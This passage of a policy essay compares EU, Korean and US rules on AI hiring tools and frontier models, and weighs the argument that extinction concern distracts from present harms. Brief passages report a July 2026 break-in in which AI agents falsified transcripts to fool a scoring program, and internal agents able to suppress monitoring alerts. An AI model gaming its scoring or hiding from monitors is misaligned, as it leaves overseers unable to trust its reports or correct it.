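In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office. If a company makes a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the AI Office now supervises the company's compliance for both. If the tool's vendor uses another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool. Employers remain under national supervision unless they belong to the same corporate group as the vendor. Two applicants with the same complaint about similar software could therefore have to rely on different regulators.

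South Korea's science ministry oversees both hiring software and advanced models under the Basic Act, although other agencies enforce data protection and medical device law. This arrangement makes it easier to see when a fault in a model is causing problems in products built on it. It also requires one ministry to understand hospital alarms, recruitment and cyberattacks.

Both laws regulate a hiring tool mainly based on its use and a model mainly based on its capability or training computation, so neither uses one test for both kinds of harm.

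The two halves of the EU Act share more of their tools. The maximum fine is the same for breaking the main high-risk duties and for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Both halves also require companies to report serious incidents, using the same definition. But draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the reporting requirements as separate duties under different articles. Makers of high-risk systems usually report to national authorities, while developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office. If a flaw in a model caused biased hiring in five countries, regulators would have to combine several reports to find the common cause.

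## Separate laws for each: the United States

No single American law covers both kinds of harm. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so the states have written most of the rules, usually addressing the two separately. Colorado regulates software that influences important decisions about people, whatever model the software uses. California, New York and Illinois each have a law for companies that build the largest models, and those laws apply regardless of how the models are used.

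### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in 2024. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law, and it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer could therefore break the law by failing to look for bias, even if nobody had complained. The law also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

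It never took effect. StateScoop reported that technology companies complained about its cost and likely effect on innovation. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up proposed a very different law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises the challenge's practical argument that almost any system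 produces some disparities, so companies that fear liability will adjust their software until the disparities disappear.

This is a real danger, but a duty of reasonable care does not necessarily require equal results. A company could meet that duty by testing its tool and dropping a criterion that adds little.

Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the point. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which passed with broad bipartisan support. HR Dive noted that xAI would have 28 days after a new law to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint, which would have made the deadline 11 June. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*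 (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing in October and enforcement as still suspended. However, the April order concerned the 2024 law, and xAI would need a different argument against the replacement, which no longer contains the duty it attacked.

The replacement law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes. It does not require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias before using it.

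### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about a job, a home, a loan, education, insurance, health care or essential government services. Ranking or scoring people can be enough, so having a recruiter give final approval doesn't by itself exempt an employer.

Suppose the woman whose CV scored below the cut-off lives in Colorado. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent notice on its website is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.

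She might find that the tool had recorded six years of experience as six months. The law lets her seek a correction of factual errors like this one, but not of opinions, predictions or scores.

She can also ask a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the rejection, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. The reviewer must also look at the available evidence rather than default to the software's output. Uber's reviews of suspected fraud in the Amsterdam case fell short of this standard. But employers only have to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a company rejects 4,900 applicants for one job, a fifth of them ask for a review, and each review takes ten minutes, the company will need about 163 hours of staff time. It could plausibly argue that this is too much.

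These rights are most useful when something has gone wrong in one person's case. They do little to reveal bias against a group, but an applicant who knows which tool scored her can more easily join a lawsuit over that tool.

The state's existing discrimination law still applies, and SB 26-189 makes clear that it can cover vendors as well as employers. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* had to work out that question under federal law. Each company is liable for its share of the fault, and a vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended. SB 26-189 also voids contract clauses that make one company cover the cost of the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

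An applicant can't sue over a missing notice or explanation. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, but companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly don't get this grace period. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

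### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft on 11 August, a revised draft on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

Much of the argument is about when software "materially influences" a decision. The October draft presumes that it does if the decision-maker saw the software's output about a person and made a decision that agreed with it. An employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because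 it would also apply to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds.

That is true, but it is hard for an outsider to prove that software swayed somebody. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that people tend to follow biased recommendations, which is a good reason to make the employer show that its recruiter thought independently.

Business and consumer groups both dislike the draft. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and calls the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around. EPIC, a privacy group, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

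California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January, under the state's privacy law. They are stricter in some ways, since a business must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. An employer would fall outside California's rules if its recruiter understood a tool's ranking, weighed it against other information and had the power to reject it. In Colorado the same employer would probably still owe the applicant an explanation.

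### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in 2026. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as in South Korea, and put their heaviest duties on large developers. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

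A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the framework must cover the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), internal governance, and the company's release and internal use of its models. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments.

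| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalties are small compared with the EU's, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

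A framework's usefulness depends on what the company puts in it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI write a better one.

Illinois tries to solve this with a yearly audit by an outside firm, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for developers' business by being lenient. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is vague in such a new field, and gives no state agency explicit power to write more precise standards.

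#### Would the laws have caught the July break-in?

The state laws have one advantage over the EU AI Act here. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a model's release, while SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover internal use of its models. If OpenAI's models were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the company needed a plan for managing catastrophic risks from them, even though it never intended to sell the research prototype.

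The duty to report the break-in is less clear. The state definitions of a critical incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, and nobody was hurt in July. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The July agents falsified some of their transcripts, but apparently to fool the scoring program. The ability of OpenAI's internal agents to suppress monitoring alerts, disclosed in October, fits this part of the definition better.

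OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the break-in counted as a reportable incident, the company would have had until 23 July to report it under a 72-hour rule, and until 4 August under California's normal deadline. But none of these deadlines starts before a company discovers the incident, and OpenAI's main failure was taking so long to notice. California's suit against the company relies on older laws instead.

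### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A developer's safety framework does not have to cover harm that falls outside this definition.

Suppose a biased system costs a million people $2,000 each in lost pay. The total harm is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but it comes from a million separate decisions, so it fails the single-incident test.

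The federal bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026 leaves out the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. This removes one obstacle to covering biased pay, but others remain. Pay that somebody never received is hard to describe as damage to property, and the system may be far too small to count as a frontier model. The definitions also cover only certain kinds of risk. SB 53 lists help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. Biased pay is none of these, so it still isn't covered.

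The omission could matter for other harms, such as an agent built on a frontier model stealing $2,000 from each of a million people over a year.

| Harm totalling $2 billion | SB 53 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack by a frontier model destroys property | Covered | Covered |
| A frontier agent commits a million thefts over a year | Doubtful, as there may be no single incident | Probably covered |
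| Biased software costs a million people $2,000 each in pay | Not covered | Not covered |

Deaths raise a similar problem. If a medical assistant built on a frontier model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 hospitals, SB 53's definition would not apply because there would be no single incident. Under the federal draft, the deaths would add up to more than 50, but bad medical advice would still have to be one of the kinds of risk it covers.

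Deleting two words would therefore help with frontier harms that accumulate, but it would not make a catastrophe law address discrimination. To do that, legislators would have to count lost income, drop the list of dangerous events and cover much smaller models. The law would then apply to so many companies that duties designed for a few large developers would no longer make sense.

### The federal draft: developing a model or using it

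Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would create federal rules much like those of the three states. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Violations could cost them $1 million a day.

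The draft's audit requirements improve on Illinois's. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke licences. Bullock considers this the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but notes that the draft does not make clear what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

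The draft changes the definition of a critical incident so that developers would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, which would make it easier to cover an event like the July break-in. But it drops cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Congress would do better to keep those cases, because they are among the most useful warnings of loss of control.

In exchange for these federal rules, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. General laws and laws on the use of AI would stay in place. This is much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of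 state laws* (2026).

The boundary is hard to apply to a hiring tool, although it looks sensible at first because it resembles the difference between model-based and use-based rules. For example, a state worried about sex bias might choose the name-swapping test that researchers have used on language models.

A state that makes vendors run the test before selling a tool is regulating development, which the draft defines to include training a model and evaluating its safety or capability before deployment. If the state instead makes employers run the same test every three months, it is regulating use, and the law should survive.

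Suppose an employer runs the test and finds bias. State law forbids the employer to keep using a biased tool, but only the vendor can retrain the model. If retraining is the only practical way to comply, the vendor could argue that the rule on employers in effect regulates development. That argument would be much weaker if the employer could fix the problem by switching off a feature or changing a setting. The law's survival could therefore depend on a technical detail that legislators did not know when they wrote it.

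Courts have accepted arguments of this kind. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban in effect did this, so federal law overrode it.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new law, but that seems too strong for the law as a whole. The duty to describe a tool's training data is vulnerable, since Trahan's office expects the draft to preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data. The employer's duties to explain and review a rejection, however, apply after deployment, and the draft expressly protects state laws on use. A court could strike down the vendor's duties and leave the applicant with most of her rights, though the employer might then have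 less information to give her.

The draft would preempt state rules on developing *any* AI model, but its own safety duties cover only frontier models. If a state required vendors to test hiring tools for bias, federal law could remove that requirement without replacing it.

This helps explain why some people who want strong rules on frontier models oppose the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock would accept directly replacing state frontier laws with federal ones, but not the draft's current wording.

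The Trump administration is also pressing states to regulate less. In March 2026 it asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI safety and discrimination, which angered lawmakers in states with such laws (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026). A further proposal in July singled out Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

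### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

In July, House members from both parties introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A shorter bill gives members fewer unrelated provisions to object to, but both chambers must pass it before it can become law and bind anyone.

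The executive branch has moved faster. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary security tests of frontier models before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The government can therefore act against a particular model without a new AI law, but Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting the decision.

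On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord is not only about machines far more capable than people.

The deadlines followed on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards those auditors should expect them to meet.

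The accord could still produce outside audits sooner than Congress does, and it applies to companies wherever they are based in the country. But it is voluntary, so a company can leave it or interpret it in its own favor. A company that publicly promises an audit and then misleads people about it might break consumer protection law, but the promise creates no new government penalty.

### Layoff notices

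The June draft would also require an employer planning a mass layoff to give 60 days' notice if AI was a "substantial factor". The notice would have to describe the AI, estimate what share of the job losses it caused, and list any retraining the employer had offered.

Connecticut has had a simpler rule since 1 October 2026. Employers that file a mass layoff notice must tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. This could give officials better evidence, although employers will often find the answer debatable. For example, a company might buy software, lose a large customer and cut 200 jobs in the same year.

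Neither rule deals with job quality. A warehouse that raises its hourly targets may even hire more people.

### Which laws reach the four cases

| | Sepsis alarm | Automated hiring | Platform pay | July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mostly exempt | Yes | Only for employees | No |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | No | No | Partly: frameworks cover internal use, but the duty to report is doubtful |
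| Great American AI Act draft | No | No new protection, and it could remove state rules | No | Yes, for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act bill | No | No | No | Audits and transparency reports only |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | Voluntary audits and safety teams |
| Layoff notices | No | No | No, unless there is a mass layoff | No |

The table assumes that each system would be in use while the law was in force and that OpenAI's models exceeded the computation threshold. It leaves out older laws on discrimination, medical devices and hacking, which can apply whether or not AI is involved.

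Colorado's list of important decisions includes health care, but the law exempts most work by hospitals and their suppliers, as well as medical devices that the FDA oversees. Epic's original alarm did not need FDA review, yet the hospital exemption would cover it. Patients would get only a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies.

For workers, the law covers decisions about pay as well as hiring, but only where an employment relationship exists or may exist. A platform that treats its drivers as independent contractors can argue that it owes them nothing under the law. Even for employees, the law excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they affect matters such as pay or access to the job. A warehouse worker could ask why software recommended dismissing them, but probably could not ask why it set such a fast pace of work.

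## Does concern about one kind of harm crowd out the other?

The same politicians often write the laws on both hiring software and frontier models, and they have limited time. Some critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms, while others say familiar problems keep governments from preparing for a catastrophe.

### The statements of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they refused. It also called for watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

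The first work in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

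The two sides disagreed less about remedies than this suggests. Gebru and colleagues supported watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. They wanted companies to answer for what their products generate, which is close to the letter's demand for liability. But they wanted these rules to protect workers, artists and migrants, and they regarded the "powerful digital minds" in the letter as imaginary.

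The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. Its single sentence calls preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Signing committed them to nothing in particular, which made it easier for critics to suspect their motives. Kasirzadeh also signed, and later argued that ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe.

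### The distraction argument

Journalists, funders and legislators can deal with only so many problems at once, and critics who call extinction talk a distraction claim that it takes some of their attention away from present harms. Many add that the warnings benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful and letting the companies avoid questions about what those products do today.

Gebru still holds this view. She said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives were lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. The interview was broadcast two days after companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Bender told the BBC in May that companies were "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI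 companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that governments can use talk of human-level AI as an excuse to do nothing about current systems.

Concern about one kind of harm can grow without taking attention from the other, even when total attention is limited. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, including four on AI, all about bias. After a scare about frontier models, it adds four hearings on loss of control. If these replace hearings on farming, bias still gets four hearings, although its share of the AI hearings falls by half. Bias gets fewer hearings only if the new ones replace some of those about bias.

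*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms, premise by premise, and found it largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms had not fallen as talk of existential risk spread, and in some cases it had grown. But the paper also describes one way the two concerns could compete. Cleaning biased text out of training data may help with discrimination but do nothing about loss of control, so a funder who cares about both still has to choose between remedies.

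The claim about motives is a separate matter, because a company can profit from a true warning and can try to distract people without succeeding. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The timing fits her theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the executives were reacting to the summer's break-ins, which investigators had described in detail only two weeks earlier.

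Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, warns that debates about new legal regimes should not distract from the fact that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" (quoted in Lind, 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*). Khan also supports new rules, and her point applies to frontier risk as much as to bias. For example, California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in under laws much older than AI.

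### The reverse charge

People worried about frontier risk likewise complain that attention to present harms crowds out their concern. Rules against a catastrophe have to exist before it happens. But present harms produce new victims and new data every year, so a government that insists on dealing with documented harms first may never write those rules. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply in a scholarly journal, treats this as an example of critics pushing existential risk aside or into the distant future.

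By September 2026 the complaint was coming from the political left too. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) listed the summer's incidents and called for aggressive regulation. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. People who accept a figure like that will think governments should set aside almost everything else, while those who think Hubinger has no basis for it will see little reason to take time from people whom software is rejecting or underpaying now. Much of the disagreement is about this probability, which nobody has a good way to measure.

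In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) criticised fellow socialists who dismiss alarm about AI risk as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. He was defending Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had just announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

Many people now take both kinds of harm seriously rather than choosing between them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accept that long-term risks matter but object to how much attention superintelligence gets while today's capable models go ungoverned. In March 2026 the publisher of the pause letter joined trade unions, churches and the consumer group Public Citizen in a declaration of 33 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes the declaration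 as covering human control of AI as well as concentrated power and harm to children. Its supporters range from Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon.

### Do extinction headlines make people care less about bias?

The best test of the distraction argument is a set of three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split equally between the United States and the UK. They recruited participants through a survey platform, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

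Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject matter would differ.

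Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions were whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how far those ratings moved compared with the control group. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result.

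| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, out of 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, the usual 5% cut-off would produce three or four "significant" results even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly significant.

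The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and after adjustment it narrowly missed the significance cut-off (p = 0.051). Study 3 tested the same question with more people and had each of them rate every statement about immediate harms, rather than just one as in Study 2. The fall did not reappear, so it was probably due to chance, although it is still possible that there is a small effect on how serious people think immediate harms are.

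Participants in Study 3 thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction have not moved the public to sustained action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their study comes from organisations that want to mobilise people and so had a practical reason to find out. If it is this hard to interest people in extinction, the subject is unlikely to be taking much of the public's attention from anything else.

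The experiments can't show what happens over years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. They also took place two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and reports of a real attack may affect people differently than speculation does.

A larger limitation is that these results measure public concern, not legislative time, funding or enforcement. A participant can give every risk a ten, but a legislature with limited time can't pass every bill, and a regulator with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in discrimination and one in cybersecurity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: the results count against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether it happens in institutions.

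### Two research communities

Researchers have looked for this effect in AI research itself. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety mostly concerns control of advanced systems, while AI ethics mostly concerns present harms. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Only 609 papers mixed the two.

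They then looked at who had written papers together and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of at most five collaborations linked 17% of the pairs made up of one researcher from each community, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had nothing to do with who worked with whom.

The division is real, but parts of Roytburg and Miller's paper overstate it. They warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that dependence would appear in any network where a few people write a great many papers. And among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields.

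Roytburg and Miller did not count citations, so researchers in the two fields may read each other's work more than they collaborate. Separation also doesn't show crowding out, because both fields can grow without any contact between them, and the almost equal number of papers gives no sign that safety research has displaced ethics research. Separation could still matter if governments take advice from only one side. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped its coverage of bias to concentrate on frontier AI, which is a clear if small example of one subject displacing the other.

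### What lawmakers did in 2025 and 2026

News coverage gives little support to the idea that extinction has taken over the debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of media coverage worldwide, found that existential risks accounted for 6.7% of North American coverage of AI risks, compared with 32.9% for risks to legal and other rights. The highest share for existential risks in any region was 9%. The coverage studied predates the 2026 break-ins.

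State legislators paid even less attention to loss of control. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by US state committees on AI and found that 61% raised discrimination and toxic content, while none discussed AI that pursues its own goals, a topic that nearly half of the research literature used for comparison covered. The committees' interest in discrimination did not stop legislators in California, New York and Illinois from passing frontier laws, although the reports alone look like evidence that concern about existing harms crowds out concern about frontier risks.

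The timing of recent legislation seems to fit the distraction argument better, although dates alone don't show that concern about frontier risk displaced concern about discrimination. California and New York passed their frontier laws in 2025, the year Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination. In 2026, Colorado replaced that law with a narrower one, and the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses while it began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

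Most of this pattern predates the July break-in, so the shock of that attack can't explain it. Colorado replaced its law in May, and EU legislators were already discussing the delay in January. The shock does help explain what followed. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the AI companies, and that the companies wanted the government to step in. Within three months of the attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and companies signed the White House Accord. But work on present harms had not stopped, since the Dutch fine against Uber came in August, when the alarm was greatest.

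Cost better explains why the laws were weakened. A frontier law applies to perhaps ten very large developers, while a law on hiring software applies to every employer that uses it. As a hypothetical example, if compliance cost each of ten developers $5 million and each of 50,000 employers $20,000, the developers would pay $50 million in total and the employers $1 billion. The hiring law would also have 50,000 potential opponents, spread across every legislator's district.

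Business lobbying turns those costs into political pressure. The companies that fought Colorado's law and the officials who defended the EU's delay gave reasons such as cost, constitutional objections and late technical standards. None argued that action against discrimination should wait because extinction was more urgent. Stated reasons are not always the real ones, but if fear of catastrophe had weakened these laws, someone would probably have cited it.

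Lobbyists have opposed frontier rules as well. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) quotes a technology executive who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". It also cites a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner argue that the two camps help lobbyists by attacking each other. If they are right, the quarrel itself is the problem, whichever harm deserves priority. This is plausible, but they rely on their knowledge of Washington and do not measure the effect.

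The federal Great American AI Act draft comes closest to a direct trade-off between protections against the two kinds of harm. An aide to Representative Lori Trahan said the final bill would make frontier developers do whatever their auditors consider necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In return, the draft's three-year preemption would probably stop states from making vendors test hiring software for bias. A member of Congress who cares about both harms would have to give up some protection against one to get more against the other. The drafters deliberately tied the two together as part of a deal, so this trade-off has little to do with competition for attention.

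## Arguments for one framework and for several

Three law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, think legislators can provide both kinds of protection. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they propose that governments regulate both AI as a technology, starting with its design, and what people do with it. Companies would need a licence before developing a new system or applying AI in a new context. Narrower laws, such as those against biased decisions, would remain useful.

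Advocates of a single framework argue that both kinds of harm arise at every stage from design to use, that rules for present harms prepare the way for rules on later harms, and that concern about either kind adds political support for dealing with the other.

### Harm at every stage

The sepsis alarm fits the claim about stages well. Epic chose a poor definition of sepsis when it designed the model, hospitals chose a threshold when they installed it, and frequent false alarms gave busy staff a reason to ignore it. The causes of the July 2026 break-in lay in testing and perhaps in training, before OpenAI had a product to release.

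Arbel and colleagues describe a case that no rule on how AI is used would cover. While OpenAI was training an early language model, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. That model could do little damage, but a similar mistake in a model that can hack would be far more serious.

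Platform pay fits less well, because Uber's software may contain no fault at any stage, and checking its design more closely would not shorten drivers' waits.

The professors also argue that many harms are inherent in the technology, and that sorting people using historical data inevitably leads to discrimination. This is too strong, since an algorithm that Li, Raymond and Bergman built from a company's recruiting data chose a more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters did.

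Even where harm does arise at every stage, one set of inspectors may not have the expertise to find it. Checking Epic's design requires knowing how hospitals record sepsis, while checking OpenAI's tests requires knowing how to isolate a network.

A licence for AI as a technology would also have to specify which systems it covers. The definition in the US Code, which Arbel and colleagues quote, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people set. Epic's original formula would qualify, and so might a spreadsheet that filters job applicants. If each health care organisation counted as a new context, the 95 that were using Epic's revised model in 2025 would have needed 95 approvals for one product.

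### Do early rules prepare later ones?

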